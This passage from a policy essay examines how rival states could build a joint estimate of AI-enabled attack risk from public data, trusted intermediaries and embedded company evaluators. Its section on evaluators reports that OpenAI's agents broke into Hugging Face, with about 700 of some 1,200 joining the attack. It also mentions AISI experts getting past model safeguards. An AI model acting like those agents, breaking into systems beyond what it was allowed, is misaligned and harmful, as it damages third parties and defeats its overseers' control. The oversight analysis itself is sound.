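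Counting licensed chips as delivered chips would be a similar mistake. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, dates the approvals from December 2025 to May 2026 and says it was unclear how many chips had shipped. Nvidia said it had stopped sending H200s, the main Nvidia chip involved. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the new policy. The comparison is loose because the approvals also cover AMD chips, but counting approvals as deliveries could overstate this part of China's supply about twentyfold.

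Some published estimates cannot be reproduced. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. SemiAnalysis did not disclose its chip count or explain in its report how it converted that count to power. If the power figure included cooling and other equipment, the number of chips would be much lower. The parties might list such a figure as a claim, but they should not use it as an input to their risk estimate.

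Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that these chips supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power, and Grunewald thinks rented and smuggled chips together make up almost half. These figures fit badly with Epoch's. If two-fifths of the total is rented and a third of the remainder is smuggled, the two together make up about three-fifths, not almost half. Different dates or definitions may explain the gap, and a joint team could ask all three publishers whether they do.

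In the invented example, researchers have produced the best public numbers for the input that matters least to the decision about the 1% limit. Even a perfect chip count would help only a little. A group planning an attack needs access to only one capable model, so c would change much less than fivefold between Epoch's low and high totals.

### Tests of released models

For s and b, the broadest public government source is the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes it as a shared evidence base for government, industry and researchers. The report pools results to show trends rather than to compare particular models or developers. AISI also keeps the details of its high-risk test tasks secret to prevent misuse.

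Pooling protects developers but makes the results harder to use. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one as the other. The summary doesn't name the models, so someone estimating b for a particular model can't tell whether it resembles the weaker or the stronger of the two. AISI did find weaknesses in every system it tested, so b should not be close to zero for a skilled and persistent group.

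One input for estimating s is an AISI study in which people without a scientific background tried to write laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet. The effect on s depends on the success rate without AI. A rate of 1% would rise to about 4.5%, and a rate of 20% would rise to 54%. Writing a feasible protocol is also only one step of an attack, and carrying it out takes other skills.

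The results go out of date quickly. AISI covered models released up to October 2025 and estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete was doubling at least once every eight months. If that continued, by November 2026 the best models could handle tasks at least three times as long as those the newest models in the report could complete. AISI adds that it may generally underestimate what models can do at their best. Both are reasons to raise the top of the range for s more than the bottom.

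Open-weight models are the most useful subjects for a public-only estimate because any state can download and test them. AISI cites outside data that puts them four to eight months behind the best closed models. If public tests show that an open-weight model is good enough to help with a catastrophic attack, and that a competent group can remove its safeguards, then c and b are both about 1. The public-only range then runs from 1 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.0025 × 1 = 0.00025 attacks a year to 0.4, so the top is 1,600 times the bottom instead of 256,000 times. This range is slightly narrower than the one the parties started with when they had hidden evidence, although the test results that narrow it are bad news.

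Released models may even contain evidence about hardware. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found "fingerprints" of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese models. Such traces could show which chips a developer used, but not whether it rented them abroad or bought them from a smuggler.

### Releasing part of a secret

Governments can improve a public-only estimate without declassifying whole files. *Unveiling Public Safety* (Pfaff and Ripley, 2024) recommends publishing an agency's main judgements without the raw reporting, as a sanitised summary does, because adversaries can sometimes trace a detailed disclosure to its source, then arrest that person or feed them false information. For s, a summary might give the kind of attack, the attacker's skill and the estimated chance of success, but no test questions.

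A range reveals less than an exact number, provided the agency fixes the possible ranges in advance. For example, if the agency can report the count N only as 1 to 5, 6 to 10, or 11 to 20, readers can't tell when N rises from 19 to 20. If it instead centred a new range on N each time, readers could find N by taking the midpoint.

A yes-or-no answer reveals even less, but the agency must commit to answering before it knows whether the answer is convenient. If State A answers "Are there four groups or fewer?" only when the answer is yes and otherwise declines to comment, everyone will soon learn that a refusal means no.

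Delay can also make a release safer. When the committee published the licence figures, the latest approvals among them were almost six months old. A delay that long does little harm to an estimate of chip stocks, which change slowly, but much more to an estimate of s, since Anthropic replaced its most capable model after 12 weeks.

Whatever form a release takes, someone chooses what to include, so it can be accurate and still give a slanted picture. The House Foreign Affairs Committee published its figures on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and highlighted approvals for companies that the Pentagon links to China's military. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that two days earlier, the Commerce and Justice departments had described their investigation of Megaspeed after a senator accused Commerce of acting too slowly. They gave the dates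 when agents asked Nvidia for records and visited the company. Those dates bear on the accusation of delay, but estimating c requires a count of missing chips.

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence shows how large the slant can be. It is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds, which can be converted back to a probability. For example, if everybody starts with a 2% probability that a catastrophic AI-assisted attack will happen within ten years, their prior odds are 1 to 49.

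Suppose State A holds ten independent reports on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Five double the odds and five halve them, so together they leave the probability where it started, at 2%. If State A declassifies only the five alarming reports, readers who start from the same 2%, or odds of 1 to 49, will double those odds five times, get 32 to 49, and conclude that the chance is about 40%, even though every report they read is genuine. State A could partly correct this by saying how many reports it holds and how many point each way. Readers would then know that five reassuring reports are missing, without learning what they contain.

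Byman found that some allies fear the United States shares only the intelligence that supports its preferred policy. A 2016 study estimated that South Korea got 85% of its intercepts and imagery of North Korea from the United States, which left it poorly placed to challenge American findings. Some South Koreans claim that Washington knowingly gave them false information that North Korea, rather than Pakistan, had sold nuclear material to Libya. Whether or not they are right, such suspicion helped persuade South Korea to build its own interception capability. A state that suspects its partners of sharing evidence selectively for a joint estimate may likewise decide to collect its own.

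### Ukraine in 2022 and Iraq in 2002

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, US officials repeatedly published intelligence about its preparations, including satellite images and an estimate that up to 175,000 troops might take part. Pfaff and Ripley say the disclosures gave companies and allies time to plan evacuation routes, find other suppliers and strengthen their cyber defences, while protecting sources and methods. Outsiders could check some of the claims because commercial satellites were photographing the same troops, and within weeks the invasion confirmed the main warning that Russia would attack.

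The disclosures did not convince everyone before the invasion. France, an ally with its own intelligence agencies, heard the American conclusion and still reached a different one. Its military chief later said those agencies had thought an invasion would be too damaging to Russia to be likely.

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies completed a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes and released a public white paper with many of the same judgements. The classified version introduced several of them with "we judge" or "we assess". The white paper often dropped these phrases and stated the judgements as facts. It mentioned that some specialists thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for conventional weapons, not for enriching uranium. But it left out that these specialists included the Energy Department, which had the government's leading centrifuge experts. The Senate Intelligence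 Committee concluded in 2004 that the missing caveats had misrepresented the agencies' views to the public.

The classified estimate was badly wrong, and better caveats would not have corrected it, but with them readers would have known how much room to leave for error. In the invented example, summarising "s is between 0.5% and 5%" as "s is up to 5%" similarly hides the uncertainty by omitting the lower end, so a reader who uses the only number given will choose a value ten times too high if the lower end is right.

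Pfaff and Ripley conclude that agencies should release high-confidence judgements and keep the important caveats. They are right about the caveats. Favouring high confidence suits public warnings, where a false alarm damages the agency's credibility, but it would bias a joint estimate. Ten weak signs of danger can together be stronger evidence than one strong sign, yet none of the ten would qualify for release. An estimator would want all ten, each with an honest statement of how weak it is.

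Declassified intelligence about AI models is likely to resemble the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 invasion more than the warnings before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Satellite images cannot show an unreleased model's hacking ability as they showed Russia's troop buildup, and several years without an attack would not show who had been right.

### Sharing a conclusion without the evidence

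States that cannot share evidence may still tell each other their probabilities, but this is less promising than the game theorist Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem makes it sound. The theorem applies to two people who start with the same prior (their probability before seeing any private evidence) and update it correctly on what they have learned. If their new probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's figure, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then the two figures must be equal.

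The proof starts with the smallest set of possible situations that is common knowledge between the two states, meaning that both know the truth lies in it, both know that the other knows this, and so on. Because State A's figure is common knowledge, State A would report the same figure in every situation in the set. The probability of the event across the whole set is an average of the figures State A would report, so it equals State A's figure. By the same reasoning, it equals State B's figure, so the two figures are the same.

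Each assumption is doubtful in diplomacy. Delegations may start from different priors. Either state may misreport its estimate, and the other knows this. The theorem also assumes that each state knows what kinds of evidence the other could have received, which intelligence services try hard to conceal. An estimate based only on public information can at least supply the shared prior, if both states accept it before consulting their classified files.

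Two people can agree on an estimate without having used everything they know between them. Suppose each sees a different one of two tossed coins and has to estimate the chance that the coins match. Both say 50%, and each knows the other's estimate, but together they have enough information to be certain whether the coins match.

If both states start with a prior of 2% for the ten-year claim, and State A's secret evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5, State A's odds move from 1 to 49 to 5 to 49, a probability of 9.3%. State B's evidence has a ratio of 3, which gives 5.8%. If they exchange only these probabilities, each can use the shared prior to work out how strong the other's evidence is, but not where it came from.

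If the two sets of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply to 15 and the combined probability is 23.4%, far above what either state believed. If both rest on one source, such as an informant who spoke to both services, State B's report adds nothing and the answer stays near 9%. Where the evidence partly overlaps, the general rule is

combined ratio = State A's ratio × State B's ratio ÷ ratio of the evidence they share

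provided the parts they do not share are independent of each other and of the shared part, both when the claim is true and when it is false.

| How the parties combine the figures | Combined ratio | Chance within ten years | Steady yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the evidence as independent | 15 | 23.4% | 2.6% |
| Allow for a shared report with a ratio of 1.5 | 10 | 16.9% | 1.8% |
| Treat State B's evidence as part of State A's | 5 | 9.3% | 0.97% |
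| Average the two probabilities | – | 7.5% | 0.78% |

Under the earlier agreement, the parties pay $1 billion a year unless they show the yearly chance is below 1%. Whether they pay now depends on whether two intelligence services heard from the same person.

Averaging the two figures is the natural diplomatic compromise, but here it gives a lower result than either assumption about the sources. An average always falls between the two figures, so it cannot rise above both when two separate warnings reinforce each other. The Good Judgment Project partly corrects for this by pushing its combined forecasts towards 0 or 1, which assumes that the forecasters know different things. That correction makes the error worse if two services share an informant.

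Nobody can choose between these answers without knowing whether the sources overlap, and ordinary secrecy rules hide that. States A and B may have received their reports from the same ally, which exercises originator control, so neither can name it. The Iraq estimate had a related problem. US claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence controlled and American officers could not properly question. He had made the story up. If a single fabricator is the source of both states' evidence, the right answer is the 2% they started with, not 9.3% or 23.4%.

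States that cannot compare sources should therefore report the whole range from about 9% to 23%, and say that they are assuming the sources are genuine. They can narrow the range by exchanging less sensitive facts, such as the month each first received its evidence, or whether it came from a person or an intercept. Different answers would make a shared origin less likely but would not rule it out, because one service may have intercepted a conversation that the other heard about from someone in the room.

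### How far a public-only estimate can go

The main argument for excluding secret inputs is that anyone can check the result. A state does not have to trust its rival's intelligence service, and publishing the estimate puts no intelligence source at risk. The overlap problem also shrinks, because readers can trace published estimates to their origins, as they can trace Zakaria's figure to CNAS.

Critics can reply that the missing evidence is the most important part, because the best models may spend months inside a company before anyone else can test them. For deliberate misuse, though, tests of released models are a suitable basis for this year's estimate, because most attackers can use only what developers have released. These tests are not enough if thieves copy an unreleased model. They are also not enough for next year's estimate if capabilities jump, because a trend based on older models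 would miss the jump.

Rival governments' secret programmes are harder to see, but large ones leave traces. Grunewald notes that the servers a Bangkok company reportedly received in the Supermicro case would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts in total. This suggests that many of the servers went elsewhere. Analysts could use the same reasoning to detect a very large hidden computing centre, but they would learn little from it about a small team with a better training method or a programme that borrowed capacity from an ordinary commercial site.

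A government can also make the estimate less precise by publishing less, as the United States did when it told CAISI to stop releasing assessments. The parties should then widen the range rather than carry the last figure forward. Under the cautious rule, this gives governments a reason to keep publishing. With the public-only ranges, the worst case is 0.4 attacks a year, or about a 33% chance of at least one, so the parties have to pay. A government that could truthfully publish lower ceilings for s and b would bring the worst case closer to the limit, while one with alarming results would have no such incentive. Silence would therefore be evidence of bad news, but only weak evidence, since some agencies say nothing out of habit or because the law forbids it.

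Officials who know a secret cannot easily ignore it when they discuss public evidence. A delegate who knows that N is 20 will find reasons to favour the upper half of a range from 1 to 40. Each state could give the public-only work to people without clearances, who have forecast ordinary geopolitical questions about as well as cleared analysts. Cleared officials could then rerun the finished model.

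## Giving the secret inputs to a trusted intermediary

State A will not show State B its list of groups, and State B will not share its test results, but each might show them to a third party. A *trusted intermediary* is a person or body that is allowed to see hidden inputs and reports only agreed conclusions. Unlike a public-only estimate, the intermediary's estimate can use what the states privately know. The intermediary can also compare the two states' lists and count each group once, which neither state can do alone.

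### Designing the intermediary

The parties first have to decide who appoints the intermediary. Each state could name two members, and those four could pick a chair from a third country. The states could also use an existing international organisation or ask a neutral government. Whoever appoints the members can usually decline to reappoint them, so one long term protects their independence better than several short ones. Similarly, if State A provides all the funding, State B will doubt the findings even if State A never interferes.

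An official from State B who reads State A's list may have a legal duty to report it at home, or may face pressure to do so. Barring State B's nationals removes that risk but leaves State B unrepresented. As a compromise, only members from third countries could read the names, while nationals of both states could see the count and check the calculation. The number of readers should stay small. If each had an independent 1% chance of leaking in a given year, ten readers would give a 9.6% chance of at least one leak that year, and forty would give 33%.

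State A will probably want people to read its files in its own embassy, where it can watch who opens them. That works for a single figure such as a test score, but not for N, the number of groups, because someone has to match the names on both states' lists. The states could load both lists onto a computer with no network connection, in a room that opens only with a key from each state. Either state could then halt the work, but neither could read the other's file alone.

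Before the intermediary sees anything, the parties should also write down what it may disclose. This could be a number, a range, or a yes or no, which is often enough for the decision. Banning phones and notes stops readers from copying long documents, but they can still remember short details such as a name.

If State A can veto publication after seeing the answer, only answers that suit State A will be published. A safer rule lets the owner of a secret remove details but not block the conclusion. The parties should also set the publication date in advance, or a state could delay an unwelcome answer until it no longer matters.

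They also need a plan for leaks. Staff of international organisations usually have immunity from prosecution for their official acts, so the organisation may have to agree in advance to waive it. Giving each reader a copy with slightly different wording makes a leaker easier to trace. The plan should keep earlier answers in force after a leak. Otherwise, a state that disliked the latest answer could leak one of its own documents and use the leak as an excuse to withdraw.

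### Why a body that keeps secrets may receive more of them

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations, which are supposed to help states cooperate by spreading information, help more with some information by keeping it secret. A government that knows a rival has broken a rule gains by proving it, but may prefer to stay silent if publishing the proof lets others change their behaviour in ways that hurt the government. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves. Serbian leaders learned from the photographs what Germany could see, then went back and destroyed the graves.

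Company data creates the same dilemma, except that the damage comes from competitors. In 1998 Brazil accused Canada of subsidising its aircraft industry. According to Carnegie and Carson, Canada held back much of the information that could have helped its defence. In a later dispute with the European Union over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to disclose its firms' input costs. Outsiders could not tell whether it was protecting those firms or hiding a violation.

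Carnegie and Carson argue that the usual alternative, a sanitised summary, often leaves out the details others would need to act on the claim. They add that readers suspect manipulation because the state making the claim has a stake in the outcome. Telling only close allies can exclude states whose support is needed. The United States might trust Britain and Australia with raw intelligence about a secret nuclear programme, but need the votes of Ghana and Estonia to do anything about it.

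A body with good security and a reputation for neutrality can instead receive the raw material, check it, and publish a conclusion without revealing the sensitive parts. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia developed procedures for this. American officials, who had resisted sharing intelligence, then gave the tribunal important findings that helped it indict top leaders, including Slobodan Milošević. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some process for handling sensitive information.

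In their interviews and archives, Carnegie and Carson found that leaks from the bodies they studied were rare. Security does not have to be perfect either. One interviewee admitted that member states expected a few governments known for cyber espionage to get into some of his organisation's systems, but used the systems anyway because they still kept everybody else out. This reasoning applies poorly to a joint estimate between rivals, because State B may be both the government State A fears most and one of the few able to break in.

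### Evidence from nuclear inspections

In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied intelligence sharing with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states are not secretly diverting nuclear material to weapons. They collected new data on the intelligence states had given the agency and analysed every case of nuclear proliferation. They conclude that when the agency protected intelligence better, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell.

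Protection plausibly increases sharing, but the book relies on before-and-after comparisons, and other changes happened at about the same time. Carnegie and Carson argue that the end of the Cold War made reform of the IAEA possible, and it may also have made governments more willing to share. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 gave governments another reason to share. An AI negotiator can take the study as evidence that protection helps, but not as a basis for predicting how many files a new body would receive.

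An intermediary may also be unable to confirm the intelligence it receives. Several states had briefed the IAEA since the early 1990s on possible undeclared nuclear work in Iran. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) says the United States reportedly gave another briefing nearly three months before an Iranian opposition group made public accusations. Inspectors still needed Iran to let them into the suspected sites. An AI intermediary could check s, the chance that an attempt succeeds, by testing the model again. It has no site to visit to check N, so it would depend mostly on what the states' intelligence services chose to provide.

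Carnegie and Carson concede that this dependence gives the suppliers power. States tend to share evidence against rivals and withhold evidence against themselves and their friends, and nobody else knows what is missing. In the invented example, State A might tell the intermediary about only four of its 20 groups. If State B's two were among those four, the worst case would fall just under the 1% limit, and the two states would stop paying for joint security. Secrecy also conflicts with the aim of making international organisations more open, because the public cannot examine the evidence behind their decisions.

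Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both the agencies and the organisations that receive it, but considers sharing critical to verifying arms control. In both arms control and trade disputes, though, a state usually shares a secret to win a case against someone. A joint estimate offers no such incentive because it has no accused party. State A might have to pay for joint security measures if it reveals 20 groups, and a developer that reveals a high s might have its release delayed. The parties would probably need to create an incentive, for instance by giving the full result only to states that contribute.

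### Four precedents

Other bodies have handled both proprietary and classified information. The World Trade Organization (WTO) received company data in the Airbus and Boeing disputes, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, collects figures on the world's largest banks. Dutch officials reviewed American intelligence on the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. From 1991, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) used intelligence to look for banned weapons in Iraq.

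| Precedent | What the holders showed | Who saw it | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO, Airbus and Boeing | Prices, costs and other commercial secrets | Adjudicators, WTO staff and approved representatives of the two sides | Public reports with passages blanked out, and exact limits on retaliation |
| BIS data hub | Large banks' exposures to their main counterparties | A small hub staff | Confidential reports for the contributing supervisors |
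| MH17 | Secret US intelligence about the missile launch | Dutch military intelligence and a senior prosecutor | A US memorandum, with Dutch confirmation that prosecutors could use it |
| UNSCOM | Spy-plane photographs, tips and other national intelligence | Inspectors, many of them on loan from governments | Reports to the Security Council, and information that US intelligence used for its own purposes |

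The aircraft disputes come closest to a joint estimate, because arbitrators used secret inputs to produce a public number. The United States and the European Union each accused the other of illegally subsidising its aircraft maker. The WTO created a category called highly sensitive business information for material that would be most damaging if disclosed, and only approved people could read it, under strict security. In 2019 an arbitrator ruled that the United States could retaliate against up to about $7.5 billion of European trade a year. The following year the European Union won the right to retaliate against about $4 billion of American trade. Both sides accepted that the process gave these figures legal force, even though the public could not check all the inputs.

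The WTO had two advantages that an intermediary for AI risk would lack. Its members had already agreed to obey its rulings, and its adjudicators may draw an adverse conclusion when a government refuses to provide evidence. Carnegie and Carson note that to handle highly sensitive business information, the WTO also needed specialists in economics and company behaviour, which it had not needed before. A body that combines N and s would need people who understand both terrorist groups and model tests.

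The BIS hub, which began work in 2013, is useful mainly because it combines lists. Suppose three banks in three countries have each lent $10 billion to the same borrower. Each national supervisor knows only about its own bank's loan, but the hub can add up the full $30 billion. Matching State A's groups with State B's is the same kind of task. The hub sends reports back to the authorities that contribute and leaves them to decide what to do, so a bank's home supervisor gives up little control. An AI intermediary could likewise tell only the participating governments whether the estimate exceeds the limit and let them decide how to respond.

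In the MH17 case, the United States prepared a memorandum on where the missile had come from, and Dutch officials examined the classified material behind it. They could then tell investigators that the evidence supported the memorandum without making that evidence public. But when the Dutch trial court later asked for satellite images, the United States declined to provide them. The prosecution could manage without the images because it also had intercepted calls, photographs and videos. Washington accepted the Dutch reviewers because they were officials of an ally, but their review did not persuade Russia, which denied any involvement. The arrangement would suit a joint estimate between allies better than one between the United States and China.

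UNSCOM shows the risk that a government helping an intermediary may also use it to collect secrets. The inspectors needed intelligence to find what Iraq was hiding, and several governments supplied intelligence, staff and equipment. In January 1999 newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy on Iraq for its own purposes, and US officials acknowledged that American spies had worked undercover on the teams. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying and could now say it had been right. The inspectors had left before American and British air strikes in December 1998, and UNSCOM never went back.

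UNMOVIC, which replaced UNSCOM as the UN's weapons inspectorate in Iraq, hired its inspectors as UN employees, so governments no longer paid their salaries. Its head, Hans Blix, also insisted that intelligence should go only from governments to inspectors. An AI intermediary needs the same one-way rule. If a member on loan from State A's intelligence service passed State B's test results to State A, State B would be right to stop supplying them.

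### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have begun to share their own secrets with intermediaries. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what the agents had done. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cautions that the company under review still has considerable control over what outsiders can see. This investigation was also limited to a single incident that had already happened.

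In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Anthropic has gone further so far. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive this access. Anthropic's explanation applies Carnegie and Carson's argument to a company. It said that some of its safety evidence could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions.

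NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what was redacted. NDTV describes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* instead lists them as subjects that Anthropic may redact from what METR publishes. The difference matters because evaluators can base their conclusions on unpublished evidence only if they have seen it.

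The other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs approval to publish. SecureBio's work is the closest of any evaluator's to the biological part of s, but it currently has the least freedom to report its findings. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

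In a separate study, METR used such an arrangement to examine how fast Anthropic is developing its models. It worked with internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This rate is useful to anyone making forecasts for next year, and an outsider could not have measured it directly.

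METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it kept the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. A joint estimate should adopt the same disclosure rule so that readers can tell how much of the answer they are taking on trust.

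METR also saw the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and told readers that the public version understated how much development was accelerating. Readers could not have discovered this from the public version alone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Disagreements like these make an intermediary much easier to believe than one that only ever confirms its host's position.

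ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a response from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods, but a weaker one for withholding a more precise estimate of the acceleration itself. KSL reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate such estimates.

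OpenAI took until 16 November to sign agreements with four assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but judges that their access falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

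Employees may hesitate to talk to an intermediary. Before signing the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC report. Whoever is right, an intermediary that relies on interviews needs a written rule on what employees may tell it.

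How evaluators are chosen and paid also limits their independence. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. METR takes donations and refuses payment for its assessments, but developers have given it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, Accenture, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has objected to such commercial ties in an open letter. For a foreign government, the developer's power to choose evaluators is probably the larger concern, since a developer could end the access of an evaluator that criticized it by not inviting it back.

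### Britain and the United Nations

A government could also act as the intermediary. In September 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used his trip to the UN General Assembly to promote a leading role for AISI. Business Standard reports that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" between nations on AI. Donald Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

AISI is better placed than private evaluators to receive intelligence, because Britain can clear AISI's staff and already receives secrets from its Five Eyes partners. But that same month, the United States asked for new models to be kept from AISI. This weakens Britain's claim to be a broker between the United States and others, because one party temporarily controlled what the broker could see. China has a further reason for doubt, since it would have to give secrets to a member of an intelligence alliance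 that includes its main rival. Britain's offer is therefore more useful to allies than to Washington and Beijing.

The UN General Assembly established a scientific panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and their task is to summarise existing research on non-military AI for governments. The panel's broad membership could make an estimate based only on public information more acceptable to states that distrust the American and British institutes. But it has no security system for classified files and no power to demand company data. Giving it both would also change its character, because 40 is a lot of people to trust with secrets such as a list of terrorist suspects.

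| Body | Company data | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Yes, with limits on access or publication | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Yes, for agreed topics | No |
| AISI | Yes, when developers provide it | Yes, from British agencies and from allies that consent |
| UN scientific panel | Only what companies publish | No |

Private evaluators could gain some access to intelligence if governments gave them security clearances. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls for governments to share classified threat intelligence with AI developers and for better vetting of people who handle sensitive AI capabilities. These measures are meant to protect the companies, but the same clearances could help an evaluator. Clearance would not make an American evaluator seem any more neutral to China.

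None of these bodies could receive N from both Washington and Beijing. The parties could divide the work instead. Evaluators inside companies would provide ranges for s and for b, the chance that a model's safeguards fail, and would not need to know any group's name. A small panel with access to intelligence would provide N and combine it with those ranges, without needing access to any model.

### What the panel would report in the invented example

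Suppose State A gives the panel its list of 20 groups and State B gives it a list of 2. The panel finds that both of State B's groups are already on State A's list, so N is 20. It has no other secret inputs, so it follows the cautious rule and sets the other inputs to their highest values, which gives the worst case of 4.9% a year. The panel reports only that the total is above the 1% limit, and the parties pay for joint security.

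Anyone with the public formula can still work out from that answer that N is at least five. State B therefore learns that State A knows of at least three groups State B has missed, though it does not learn their names and cannot tell whether N is 5 or 20.

The panel is more useful if it also receives State B's test result of 5% for s, because it can then correct the shared figure of 0.005 attacks a year that the two states might otherwise have signed. However, its answer would also reveal more. If the panel kept c at 1 and b at 50%, the expected number for 20 groups would happen to equal s. State A knows N, so it could infer from an answer of "above 1%" that s was more than 1%, at least twice its own guess of 0.5%. If it could ask again with a limit of 3%, it would learn that s was above 3%. The terms should therefore fix one limit and one date a year for the answer. The date should not fall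 soon after a known event, because a change from "below" to "above" in the week after a developer releases a model would reveal which input had changed.

The panel could also find out whether two secret reports share a source, which made the difference between a ten-year estimate of 9.3% and one of 23.4%. A panel member with access to both files could answer this without naming the informant. If an ally supplied the reports, originator control would still apply, so the parties should get that ally's permission before they start.

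### Accepting an answer that nobody else can check

A minister who has to pay must still take the panel's inputs largely on trust, but she can check more of the calculation. The formula and the agreed ranges are public, so each state can run the calculation on its own secret figures. The states can also give the panel practice files whose answers they already know. If these look like real files, the exercise would catch careless matching of names. It would not catch a member who handled every practice file honestly and then altered the real result.

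The minister can still benefit from the answer without trusting the panel completely. Suppose the panel again receives only N, and there is a 30% chance that N is four or fewer, which would put the total below the limit. When the total is below the limit, the panel always says so. When it is above, there is a 10% chance that error or political pressure makes the panel report "below" anyway. A report of "below" then has a likelihood ratio of 10, which raises the probability that the total is below the limit from 30% to 81%. If the false "below" rate were 1%, the probability would be 98%.

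An 81% probability may not justify dropping security measures when the worst-case risk is 4.9% a year. If a second panel with the same 10% error rate also reported "below", and the two panels' errors were independent, the probability would rise to 98%. But both panels would receive their files from the same two governments, so a false or incomplete list would mislead both. A second panel would also double the number of people who might leak. It would probably be worthwhile only if the first panel's answer would change an expensive decision.

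States should worry more about false inputs than about a dishonest panel. If State A withholds 16 groups, an honest panel that calculates correctly will still get the wrong answer, and so would secure hardware. The panel can at least question State A's analysts and read the reports behind a few groups it picks at random. It should also publish how many requests for evidence each state refused, without revealing what it asked for. State B could then give less weight to a "below" result that followed a dozen refusals.

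## Calculating with inputs that nobody reveals

A human panel can match State A's groups with State B's only if somebody reads both lists, and anybody who reads a list can leak it. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed ways for the parties to learn the result of a calculation without anybody reading the secret inputs.

One way to calculate with hidden inputs is to use a *secure enclave*, a part of a processor with hardware protection designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. Enclaves can run large programs, including AI models, but the parties have to trust the company that made the chip. Another way is *secret sharing*, which splits a number into random-looking pieces that parties can compute with, though no single piece reveals the number. Secret sharing works on ordinary computers and is best for simple calculations, such as sums across groups.

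### Testing a secret model with secret questions

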